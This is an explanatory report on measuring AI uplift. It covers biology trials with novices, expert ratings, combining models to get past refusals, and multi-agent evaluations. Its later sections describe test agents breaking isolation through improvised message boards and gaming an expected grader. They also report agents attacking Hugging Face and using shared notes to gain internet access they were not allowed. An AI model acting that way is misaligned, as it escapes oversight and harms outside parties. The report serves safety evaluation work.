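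To estimate the extra harm to expect, an evaluator needs the absolute uplift and the number of people who would try. Relative uplift is easier to apply to people with a different starting point, but only roughly. It is unstable when few people succeed without help, because a change from one success in 100 to three is a threefold increase that depends on two people. It also has a ceiling when many succeed without help. If half the comparison group completes a task, no system can more than double the rate.

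### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do in biology, ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. It recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models and 76 to use the internet alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results.

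The trial ran for eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Participants received goals and had to work out for themselves which methods and materials to use. Everyone had safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI models. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including those released during the trial, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. For the internet group, the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of, including the AI summaries on search pages. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

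The preregistered main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Together, these tasks model building a virus from its genetic sequence, although the participants used a virus that naturally cannot reproduce by itself. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The measured uplift was therefore −1.4 percentage points, and the ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

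Active Site also published results for each task, including a warm-up and an extra task outside the core. The differences and ratios here come from its rounded percentages.

| Task | AI and internet (%) | Internet only (%) | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring out small volumes (warm-up) | 82 | 78 | +4 | 1.05 |
| Growing cells (core) | 69 | 55 | +14 | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16 | 18 | −2 | 0.89 |
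| Producing a virus (core) | 18 | 12 | +6 | 1.50 |
| Measuring genetic material (extra) | 10 | 7 | +3 | 1.43 |

The absolute difference between the AI and internet groups was largest for growing cells, and the relative difference was largest for producing a virus. None of these differences was statistically significant, though the one for growing cells came close (P = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group and 62.5% of the internet group grew cells, a statistically significant difference. This result is weaker evidence than one for all participants, because the people who kept attending with AI may differ from those who kept attending without it.

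Laboratory work in the trial was easier in some ways than it would be for someone acting alone, and harder in others. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project, and the DNA task was simpler than its real equivalent. But they had only eight weeks and were not allowed to study the subject outside the sessions.

### What nine successes can reveal

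Only nine people completed the core tasks. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates practically equal, at 6.5% and 6.6%, and two more would have put the AI group ahead, with 7.8%. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 10 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 7 in favour of the AI group. The result is compatible with AI having made novices somewhat less likely to finish or having doubled their chances.

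The researchers had expected many more successes. They chose the size of the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. In a separate survey, subject experts and forecasters with strong records predicted 12% and 27%. Because the real rates were so much lower, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of finding a significant effect if AI doubled the odds of success, which would raise the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The chance was 73% if AI tripled the odds, which would raise the rate to about 17%.

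The forecasters clearly overestimated how many beginners would finish in eight weeks. If novices with AI had a 27% chance of finishing, as the forecasters expected, the probability that four or fewer of 77 would do so is less than one in a million. It is less certain whether the forecasters also overestimated the relative effect of AI. They expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25 (27% divided by 12%), and that ratio is still within the trial's margin of error.

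After seeing the results, the researchers fitted a Bayesian model to the data from all five tasks. The model allowed for differences in skill between participants and assumed that the effects of AI on the tasks were related but not identical. It estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive.

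The same Bayesian model estimates the effect on the core sequence as a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. This is lower than the almost threefold effect obtained by multiplying 1.42 across the three core tasks, because the model takes account of how these participants did on those particular tasks. A ratio of 1.32 applied to the internet group's 6.6% would mean about two more people finishing out of every 100. The estimate is useful, but the researchers chose this analysis after the main one proved uninformative, and it is less trustworthy if the five tasks are not closely related.

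Partial progress was more common than completion, so it gave a clearer result. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The steps are not independent, since a person who never starts a task fails every step in it. Still, the results suggest that AI helped people start tasks and get further in them, which could matter for someone with more than eight weeks.

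### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Success rates may have been low because laboratory work depends on manual skill and judgement that nobody can learn from text. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine.

Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) give more weight to a different cause in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a later reanalysis of the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. They concentrated on a part of the DNA task that people could do entirely on a computer, choosing the right pieces from a set. By the original count, 56 people asked for the right pieces, and 12 of them completed the task. That count puts the success rate for the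 hands-on part at 21%, which suggests that manual skill was the main obstacle.

But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, only 29 people used both the right pieces and a suitable method. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the earlier figure. The models had often given wrong advice at this stage. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that people who chose wrongly might have failed in the laboratory anyway. Those who chose correctly may also have been more careful or more skilled than the rest, in which case 41% is too high for the average participant.

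If beginners failed because they lacked practical skill, a better text-based model would help them only a little, but if they failed because the model sent them to the wrong materials, a more accurate model could help the same beginners a lot. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, and that the 2025 models did much worse on badly written questions, which beginners are likely to ask.

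### A fourfold effect on computer-based tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at SecureBio and Scale AI, found a much larger effect on work done at a computer. Novices had either the internet alone or the internet and several AI models, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. On eight sets of biosecurity tasks, the novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets had results from experts using only the internet, and the novices with AI outscored those experts on three.

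The blog post *Novice Uplift?* objects that this multiple leaves out the low absolute scores, which were about 5% without AI and 17% with it, an uplift of 12 points. (Dividing 17 by 5 gives 3.4, so the 4.16 presumably comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between tasks or participants.) The objection is a good reason to report the absolute scores alongside the multiple, but 17% is less reassuring than it looks. If novices scored above experts on three of the four sets where researchers could compare them, the low percentages partly reflect how hard the questions were.

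Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two studies, because the lowest plausible effect on the computer tasks (2.63) is just above the highest in the laboratory (2.62). Newer models don't explain it either, because the novices in the computer study used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which were also available in the laboratory trial.

Having to complete several steps in a row does not fully explain why the effect was smaller in the laboratory. In the earlier example of a four-step attack, tripling a beginner's chance at one step tripled the chance of completing all four. A fourfold effect on one step would likewise quadruple the chance of completing the whole sequence if the chances at the other steps stayed the same.

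A better explanation is that AI helped less with the relevant steps in the laboratory. The internet group had eight weeks to search, watch videos and try again, and more than half of them managed to grow cells, so AI could not have multiplied that success rate by more than 1.8. The DNA task left far more room for improvement, but the models often gave wrong advice. Where the difficulty was manual, even accurate text could give only limited help. Both results can then be right, with mid-2025 models greatly improving novices' answers to hard biology questions but making much less difference to whether they could complete the laboratory work.

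The computer study also complicates the use of benchmark scores to predict uplift. Models working alone often did better than novices using the same models, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could have given. In the laboratory, a model could not work alone and depended on a person who might not notice a mistake or know what to ask next. Scale AI reports that the largest gaps between the groups appeared on longer and more complex tasks, which is a reason to test people over hours or weeks rather than with single questions.

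Most participants in the computer study (89.6%) reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, so the safeguards had not removed the uplift. However, as study participants, they had no reason to fear that a company would close their accounts.

### Ratings, recollections and estimates

Controlled trials are slow, so developers also ask for expert opinions, as when seven experts rated ChatGPT agent. Experts can notice an error or a useful shortcut that a test score wouldn't show. But they have to imagine what a less skilled person would do with and without the agent, so both probabilities in the uplift formula depend on judgement. Seven people are also too few to represent a profession. Even if all seven had agreed, about a third of similar experts could still think otherwise, because seven people chosen at random from such a group would all agree about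 one time in 20.

Anthropic ran a more elaborate exercise before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two names refer to one model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos. According to the passages of Anthropic's system card that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in thezvi, participants had 16 hours to work on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Afterwards, 13 of the 16 people in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare earths scenario said they could not have completed the task in that time without the model.

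These people had just done the work, so they knew which parts the model had done for them and which they would have found slow. Their answers are good evidence that the model felt indispensable under a tight deadline, but much weaker evidence of uplift, because nobody attempted the task without the model for comparison. People's beliefs about whether AI helps can also move in the wrong direction. In the laboratory trial, between the second and eighth weeks, the group without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while the group with AI became less convinced that it was helping.

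The question put to participants also covered only 16 hours of work. An attacker may well have a month, and a task that is impossible in two working days may be routine in that time. The graders addressed this more directly by estimating that reproducing the reports without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the reports that people had written with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. At eight hours a day, 15 days is 120 hours, or 7.5 times the 16 hours allowed. If two people worked on each report, they spent 32 hours in total, and the estimate is only 3.75 times that.

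Graders can apply the same judgement to every report, and that judgement isn't distorted by personal experience of struggling or succeeding with the model. But they see only the finished report and have to guess how someone would have produced it. The increase from 8.4 to 15 days might mean that Mythos 5.2 saves more time, or that it produced longer and more elaborate reports that would take longer to reproduce. Experts' guesses about unassisted work can be far off. For example, they forecast 12% for an internet group that achieved 6.6%.

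Doing three weeks of work in two days matters less if the resulting plan would not succeed. No report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 was highly capable at reviewing literature and at computational analysis but a poor judge of what was new or which technical details were important.

Anthropic used the exercise as part of its case that the model had not reached CB-2, the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Mythos 5.1, the lower threshold concerns helping someone with basic training, and the higher one replacing rare expert talent. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment on the forum LessWrong, agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably had not crossed CB-2. But it criticized Anthropic for relying too heavily on subjective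 ratings by a few experts and for not asking anyone outside the company to check the conclusion. Mowshowitz likewise accepts the decision on Mythos 5.2, but wants Anthropic to state what result would have changed it.

The Mythos exercise would have been much more informative with a comparison group. A second set of experts could have attempted the same scenarios for 15 working days without the model, and graders could have scored the reports without knowing which group wrote them. With 16 people per scenario, the result would still have been imprecise, but the comparison would have measured the uplift that participants and graders had to guess.

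### Novices or experts

One objection to the laboratory trial is that it studied the wrong people. A trained biologist has the practical skill to use a model's advice, which a beginner lacks, and may be missing only a piece of knowledge from a neighbouring field. An expert can also recognise wrong answers and ask better questions. Hong and colleagues suggest that this may be why their results differ from demonstrations in which AI systems sped up the work of trained researchers. On this view, a small effect on novices is not reassuring, because the people closest to being able to cause a catastrophe might gain far more.

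The main reply is that novices far outnumber experts. If 1,000 novices attempt something and AI raises each one's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2%, the expected number of successes rises from one to two. The same is true if ten experts attempt it and AI raises each one's chance from 10% to 20%. Novice uplift could therefore matter as much as expert uplift even when it is 100 times smaller in percentage points. Experts might also have succeeded without AI, in which case it added nothing except perhaps speed.

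Whether beginners or experts deserve more concern depends on how many in each group would try to cause harm, how much AI would help them and how much damage they could do. Experts could probably do more damage, because with AI they might design something new, while beginners are more likely to follow existing methods. Developers therefore have good reason to test both groups, and a threshold about helping people with basic training needs different evidence from one about replacing rare experts.

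Trials with experts are harder to run than trials with novices. An organiser of the laboratory trial, writing for METR, points out that teams of experts are harder to recruit, that success is harder to define in original research than in a known procedure, and that dangerous research needs closer supervision. Experts also differ widely in ability, which makes it hard to establish what they can do without AI. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* replied to this last concern that about 100 experts would probably be enough, because random assignment would even out the differences.

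Random assignment would make that comparison fair, but with 100 people it would still be rather imprecise. If AI doubled the experts' success rate from 20% to 40%, a trial with 50 in each group would detect the effect only about 60% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 160 experts in total. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists a 2024 trial by Anthropic that had 30 experts in three groups and found no significant uplift. With about ten people in each group, the same doubling would mean roughly two successes against four, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

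### Results for models that are already old

By the time a trial ends, developers have usually released better models. Four new frontier models appeared during the laboratory trial. Participants finished in August 2025 and the paper was published in February 2026, so the trial's data were almost 15 months old when Mythos 5.2 was released in November 2026. Four people spent more than a year preparing the trial, longer than the trial lasted. METR puts the cost at $1.9 million, within the range for major biology benchmarks, and considers skilled staff scarcer than money.

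An old trial still has some value because it measured how often novices succeed with the internet alone. Experts had previously disagreed about that rate, and it changes more slowly than AI models do. Later researchers could compare their results with it, but they would still need a new control group, because different participants or slightly easier tasks could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

Researchers can also check whether newer models still give the bad advice recorded in an old trial, as Rodriguez and colleagues did. This takes far less time than recruiting another 153 people. It can show that a particular mistake has gone, but not how many people would then have finished, because a novice who received a better answer would have asked different questions next and might have reached a different obstacle.

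The METR post suggests running trials alongside model releases instead of making every release wait for one. Developers would keep using benchmarks for each new model, and a trial about every six months would test whether those benchmarks still predict what people can do. This schedule depends on whether the developer can correct a mistake after release. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can strengthen the safeguards after a worrying result, so it may judge a few months of extra risk tolerable. Because a developer can't do this after publishing the model's weights, it would need the trial's result before releasing them.

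## Uplift to other agents

An AI model can help people or other AI models. A strong model may supply skills a weaker one lacks, copies of one model may work on a problem together, or an agent may leave notes, code or passwords that later agents use. In each case, uplift is still the difference the help makes, but testing one model alone can miss it.

### A strong model helping a weaker one

The claim that separately safe models can be unsafe together goes back to *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024). The paper considers an attacker with access to a strong model that can do difficult work but refuses harmful requests, and a weak model that complies with harmful requests but lacks the skill to fulfil them. A developer who tested either model alone would find little to worry about. An attacker who uses both may get something that neither would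 produce alone, without the strong model having to write anything harmful.

The gain from combining two models is the pair's success rate minus the success rate of the better model alone. Suppose a weak model completes 5% of a set of harmful tasks, and a strong model completes 0% because it refuses them all. If an attacker using both models completes 40%, the gain is 40 − 5, or 35 percentage points. Subtracting the strong model's 0% would wrongly include in the gain the 5% that the weak model can complete alone.

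Jones and his co-authors tested 15 pairs of models, each combining one of three versions of Claude 3 with one of five weaker models that anyone can download. In each of 300 cases, the task was to write a working program that contained a particular security flaw. GPT-4 judged the results. To check that the gain came from having two models, the researchers also had each model follow the same procedure alone. The table shows the pairs that included Claude 3 Opus, which never succeeded by itself. The gains are calculated from the better of each weak model's scores when working alone.

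| Weak model | Alone (%) | With Claude 3 Opus (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3 | 42.7 | 39.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3 | 49.7 | 25.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3 | 31.3 | 6.0 |

Llama 2 70B had the largest gain, but Mistral 7B was part of the most successful pair, because it could already do a quarter of the tasks. Across all 15 pairs, the gain ranged from −1.0 to 39.4 points, and two pairs did slightly worse than their better member alone, so combining models is not always dangerous. The exact percentages are uncertain, because an AI model wrote the test questions and another graded the answers, but grading errors are unlikely to explain a rise from 3% to 43%.

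Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, made a similar comparison with newer models and 50 harmful multiple-choice questions about biology. GPT-5 got 1.3% right when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. Combined with a small open model, it got 45.3% or 50.6%, depending on the version of the attack. The small model alone scored close to random guessing, which would be about 25% if the questions had four options each. The gain over the small model would then be 20 to 26 points, compared with nearly 50 over GPT-5 asked directly. With only 50 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points.

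A model with a large gain can still be less dangerous than one with a small gain. An older model, o3-mini, refused much less often and got 77.7% of the same questions right when asked directly. Combining it with the small model raised this by only 4 points, to about 82%. An attacker would still get more from o3-mini alone than from GPT-5 with a partner. As with uplift to people, a developer deciding on a release should compare the new pair with the best model or combination that attackers already have.

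These gains come mostly from getting around refusals. Brown and colleagues kept only questions on which several strong models without refusals agreed, and they counted the agreed answer as correct. Those models would therefore score 100%, about twice the score of GPT-5 with its partner. A developer that tests a helpful-only version of its model probably already has a higher estimate of its ability on such questions than a test of the pair would give. The pair's score mainly shows how little protection the refusals provide. Testing one system is not enough when the two have different skills, such as a language model and a program that designs proteins, because testing either one alone would not show the pair's full ability.

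### Why one agent's score does not predict a group's

Suppose each of 100 copies of an agent has a 1% chance of completing a task. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, but only if one copy's result has no bearing on another's. The same calculation applies to repeated attempts by one agent (pass@k).

Agents that share discoveries can do much better than agents working separately. Suppose a task has two steps and each agent has a 10% chance of completing each one, which gives it a 1% chance of completing both. Ten agents working separately have about a 10% chance that at least one of them finishes. If they share their results, any agent can start the second step as soon as one has completed the first. The group then needs only one success at each step, possibly by different agents, so its chance of finishing is (1 − 0.9¹⁰)², or about 42%. With 100 agents sharing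 results, success would be almost certain.

Dividing the work among agents can have an even larger effect. If a task takes 300 hours and each agent stops after 10, a single agent will score 0% however often the evaluator repeats the test, and the formula for independent attempts gives 0% for any number of agents. But 30 agents might finish the task if it splits into separate parts and they can put the parts together.

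Shared errors reduce the benefit of running many copies of one model, which have the same training and many of the same blind spots. If 100 copies, each with a 1% chance of success, always succeeded or failed together, the chance of at least one success would still be 1%. Agents in a group can also duplicate work or get in each other's way. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) describes an experiment, one of eight that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which three identical Claude agents had contradictory tasks on a shared system. Disputes of this kind can escalate into sabotage.

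A group's true chance could therefore be well above or below 63%. An evaluator cannot tell which from the 1% score, so they have to test the group.

### Controlled tests of teams

The same problem applies to an agent's propensities. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) argues that a system made entirely of compliant models can still behave unsafely, depending on the incentives and on which models influence each other. That argument is conceptual, but some experimental evidence now supports it. Anthropic found that teams of agents produced less ethical but more effective solutions than single agents did.

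In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why this happens. In one experiment, agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. In the test set of 100 patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore could not meet both goals and had to choose a balance between them.

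The researchers compared a single agent doing the whole job with a manager agent that divided the work among eight coding agents. The coding agents could not message each other, and all nine agents in the group used the same model. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model and measured the share of sepsis cases that the finished program caught.

| Model | Team's score compared with a single agent (points) |
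|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 |

For Mythos Preview, the difference means the team's program missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients with sepsis. The most capable model had the largest gap on this task but the smallest on another. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that an operator cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of single agents with the same model, and that a small gap on one task does not guarantee a small gap on the next.

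Their main explanation is diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. Agents on a team were less likely to check whether the whole program was safe, and when they noticed a problem, they often treated it as outside their assigned part. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and put one agent in charge of meeting them, with permission to change any part of the program.

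This is strong evidence that organising agents as a team can change their behaviour, because the model and the task were the same in both versions. But the goals conflicted by design, so the lower score reflects the team's propensity to balance safety and cost differently, not a weaker ability to detect sepsis. All five models were from Anthropic, and results from a team of nine may not hold for a group of hundreds.

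### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other. According to METR, about 1,200 of them improvised a way to leave messages for each other. By 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

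The agents soon divided the work among themselves. One began organising hundreds of others, and while it was active it sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the message board. Nine of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work that could be traced back to this agent. The agents also developed rules for reserving shared resources and vetoing each other's plans, though they sometimes ignored these rules or gave others only seconds to object.

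METR believes the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long run. Some agents risked failing their own tasks in experiments that could only benefit the others, occasionally under considerable pressure from other agents. A single-agent test could not have revealed this behaviour, because an agent tested alone has no other agents to help.

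A shared mistake can also make a group of agents less successful at its task and more harmful to others. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes that counted as success in the test. They did not just submit the codes, because they had concluded from the benchmark's published paper that a grader would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and METR believes the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting what they had. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to fool the check they expected, and that effort led to the attack on Hugging Face.

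It is less clear how much the agents influenced each other's decisions to join the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. Persuasion could explain this, but identical models that read the same information might also have reached the same decision separately. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson warns that misaligned behaviour may be correlated across copies in this way.

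METR had AI agents classify the reasons that 100 of the attackers gave in their written reasoning, and an attacker could have more than one. Of the 100, 97 cited information about the grader or access to it, 25 cited an assignment or a share of the work, and 21 cited helping others or strengthening the group. METR did not have time to check the classification closely. The most common reason would also have applied to an agent working alone. A controlled test could separate the effect of the information from the effect of other agents by giving a lone agent the same information and recording whether it still attacked.

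The incident shows that a large group of current agents can organise itself, share discoveries and attack an outside company without anyone telling it to. How often this would happen is still unknown, because the 1,200 agents were reading each other's messages and are therefore closer to one observation than to 1,200. There was also no comparison group of agents that had the same tasks but stayed isolated.

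The conditions were also unusual. OpenAI calls the incident "an outlier scenario" and points to the impossible tasks in the test. No model had solved 22% of the tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could reason for longer were more likely to join the board. The test ran without the usual safeguards against cyber misuse. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test, and found the rate could be more than 100 times lower with the software and instructions it uses in ChatGPT. This suggests that ordinary use is much safer, but the figure is OpenAI's own, and an attacker might not use ChatGPT's instructions.

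METR's investigation did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. Because there were about 1,300 very long records, the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, and they warn that this may have made the group under investigation look more impressive and better coordinated than it was. METR also found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the group and how much distracted it. The group had looked for a general way to fool the grader but had not found one by 13 July.

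### Material that later agents use

An agent that has stopped running can still help another agent. This uplift is the success rate of agents that start with the earlier agent's material, such as its notes, minus the success rate of similar agents that start without it. If 10% succeed without the notes and 25% succeed with them, the uplift is 15 percentage points.

The July messages had a precedent in May. OpenAI reports that on 12 May, an agent in training could not get a file it needed, so it left a note asking other agents to upload it. The next day, other agents found similar notes and began to add their own. By 26 May, agents had used information from these notes to help get internet access they were not supposed to have.

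Agents can pass on errors as well as discoveries through their notes. In July, the agent that had started the main message board gave its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent went on to organise hundreds of agents. According to METR, it had learned the false belief about the grader from its predecessor, among other things.

Deleting agents' messages may not stop them from leaving more. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the service that agents had been using to communicate, which erased the messages. Two days later, agents had found a new way to leave notes on the replacement. OpenAI explains that the research model was trained while the earlier message board existed, and that this training reinforced the use of improvised channels. The model apparently kept the habit of looking for notes and writing them after the old ones were erased.

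To measure what an agent can do alone, an evaluator therefore has to restore the test environment before every run. Otherwise, the average score may be misleading. If agents succeed in 10% of the first ten runs and 30% of the next ten because they found notes, the overall score of 20% describes neither a lone agent nor a group. Agents may also leave notes in places the evaluator cannot reset, such as the live internet, where agents left public messages during AISI's tests.

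Evaluators also need to know what is in the shared storage. OpenAI's security staff noticed on 27 June that agents were using an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The company says its incident-response leaders did not recognize the significance of the messages at the time. An agent's own log may show only that it saved a small file, and the harm becomes visible when someone traces that file to the agents that used it.

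### What to vary in a group test

An evaluator could begin by varying the number of agents, for example 1, 10 and 100. Because 100 agents use far more computing power than one, the evaluator should compare their score both with that of 100 isolated agents and with that of one agent given the same total budget. If 100 communicating agents succeed 80% of the time and 100 isolated ones 63%, communication adds 17 percentage points. Comparing the 80% with one agent's 1% would mix the effect of communication with that of making more attempts.

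The evaluator can then change which agents can communicate, because more communication can make a group safer or more dangerous. Agents may work without communicating, report to a coordinator or all write to one another. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) suggests that agents that do not form deceptive coalitions in isolation may form them in some communication networks. In the sepsis experiment, adding a group chat partly closed the gap for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, but not reliably for other models.

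The mix of models matters because a strong model may refuse what a weaker one will do, and because different models may have different blind spots. Shared memory matters because inherited notes change an agent's starting point. The evaluator should test agents both with a clean start and with material from earlier runs, including some that contains mistakes.

One objection to testing combinations of models is that there are too many. An attacker choosing from 20 models could form 190 pairs, or more than 21,000 groups of two to five. Varying the number of copies of each model and how they communicate creates more combinations, as does each new release. Jones and colleagues accept that any new model could create new risks, and they recommend that developers keep testing combinations for as long as a model is in use.

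The number is more manageable if the evaluator tests only a few settings for each factor. Two group sizes, communication on or off, one model or a mixture, and a clean or an inherited memory make 16 arrangements, or 480 runs at 30 runs each. Srinivasan and colleagues tried about 15 arrangements with each of five models on the sepsis task, which comes to more than 2,000 runs if they ran each combination their usual 30 times.

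Choosing a few combinations that can stand in for the rest is harder. In the 2024 experiment on security flaws, Llama 2 70B scored between 39.0% and 42.7% whichever version of Claude it worked with, so testing one of those pairs would have been nearly as informative as testing all three. But an evaluator who picked only the weak model that scored best on its own would have chosen Mixtral, whose largest gain was 6 points, and missed Llama 2 70B's gain of 39 points. The sepsis results are another reason for caution, because the model with the largest gap on that task had the smallest gap on another.

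Very large groups are also expensive to study. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 in computing credits just to analyse the July incident. Few evaluators could afford to run a thousand agents for several days and repeat the test 30 times, so they will have to judge large groups partly from small ones, even though some behaviour may appear only in large groups.

The objection means that evaluators cannot claim to have cleared every combination of agents, but it is a weak reason to test none. They can start with what a serious attacker would probably use, such as the strongest available partner model, as many agents as the attacker could afford, and free communication between them. If that group succeeds, the developer has found a danger that a single-agent test would have missed. If it fails, the result gives some reassurance about weaker groups but doesn't set a strict upper limit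 on what they can do, because too much communication can itself cause a group to fail.

A developer can also limit the number of agent combinations its own product allows. OpenAI's models can start a small number of helper agents through an official tool, and the company can test those arrangements directly. It would also have to test whether agents meant to be separate really are, since in July they were not. These limits do not restrict models that people can download. They also give little protection when an attacker combines the developer's model with someone else's, because the developer sees only the requests sent to its own model.

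## Warning levels below the High threshold

A developer that adds safeguards only after a test shows danger may add them too late, because the test may have missed part of the model's ability and safeguards take time to build. Developers can allow for this by acting at a score below the one they associate with danger.

### Thresholds, indicators and warning levels

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, normally described in words, at which a developer's framework requires stronger safeguards. An indicator score is a test result that suggests a model may have reached that level. A warning level is a lower score on the same test, at which the developer begins closer testing or work on safeguards. Suppose a developer's threshold is that a model can guide a beginner through making a known biological weapon. The developer might choose 60% on a laboratory troubleshooting test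 as the indicator score and 42% as the warning level. A model that scores 50% would not count as dangerous, but the developer would examine it more closely and start preparing safeguards.

OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds", which are scores on its automated tests. If a model stays below them, the company's Safety Advisory Group may recommend no further action, so a threshold set too high can end the investigation too early. OpenAI writes that it accounts for ability its testers may have missed, but its framework does not specify how many points to allow for this.

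The framework has some early triggers that are not numerical. If a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, OpenAI starts work on safeguards before making a formal finding. The advisory group can also order slower, more expensive tests when automated results suggest that a model is close to Critical. These rules leave a lot to the group's judgement, but the company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can make decisions without it.

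### What High and Critical mean

OpenAI's current definitions date from April 2025. High means that a model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. Critical means that a model creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must have safeguards during development. The table shortens the definitions and marks whether each concerns help to people (uplift) or what the system does by itself (autonomy).

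| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help to create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 (uplift) | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat (uplift), or, with equipment connected, completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a threat without human intervention (autonomy) |
| Cybersecurity | Removes limits on the scale of attacks by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice (mostly autonomy) | Finds unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and builds working attacks on them without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal (autonomy) |
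| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 (uplift) | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months (autonomy) |

These differences determine which test is relevant. For High in biology, the best evidence would come from comparing beginners with and without the model, as in the laboratory trial with 153 novices. For Critical in cybersecurity, an evaluator can give an agent a general goal against a well-defended system and see what it does. High in cybersecurity is harder to classify because the danger is that human attackers can do more, but the agent does the extra work for them.

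The fixed baselines of 2021 and 2024 keep a series of small increases from going unnoticed. They also make the biology threshold harder to test over time, because participants in a new trial would have to work without tools that have become common since 2021.

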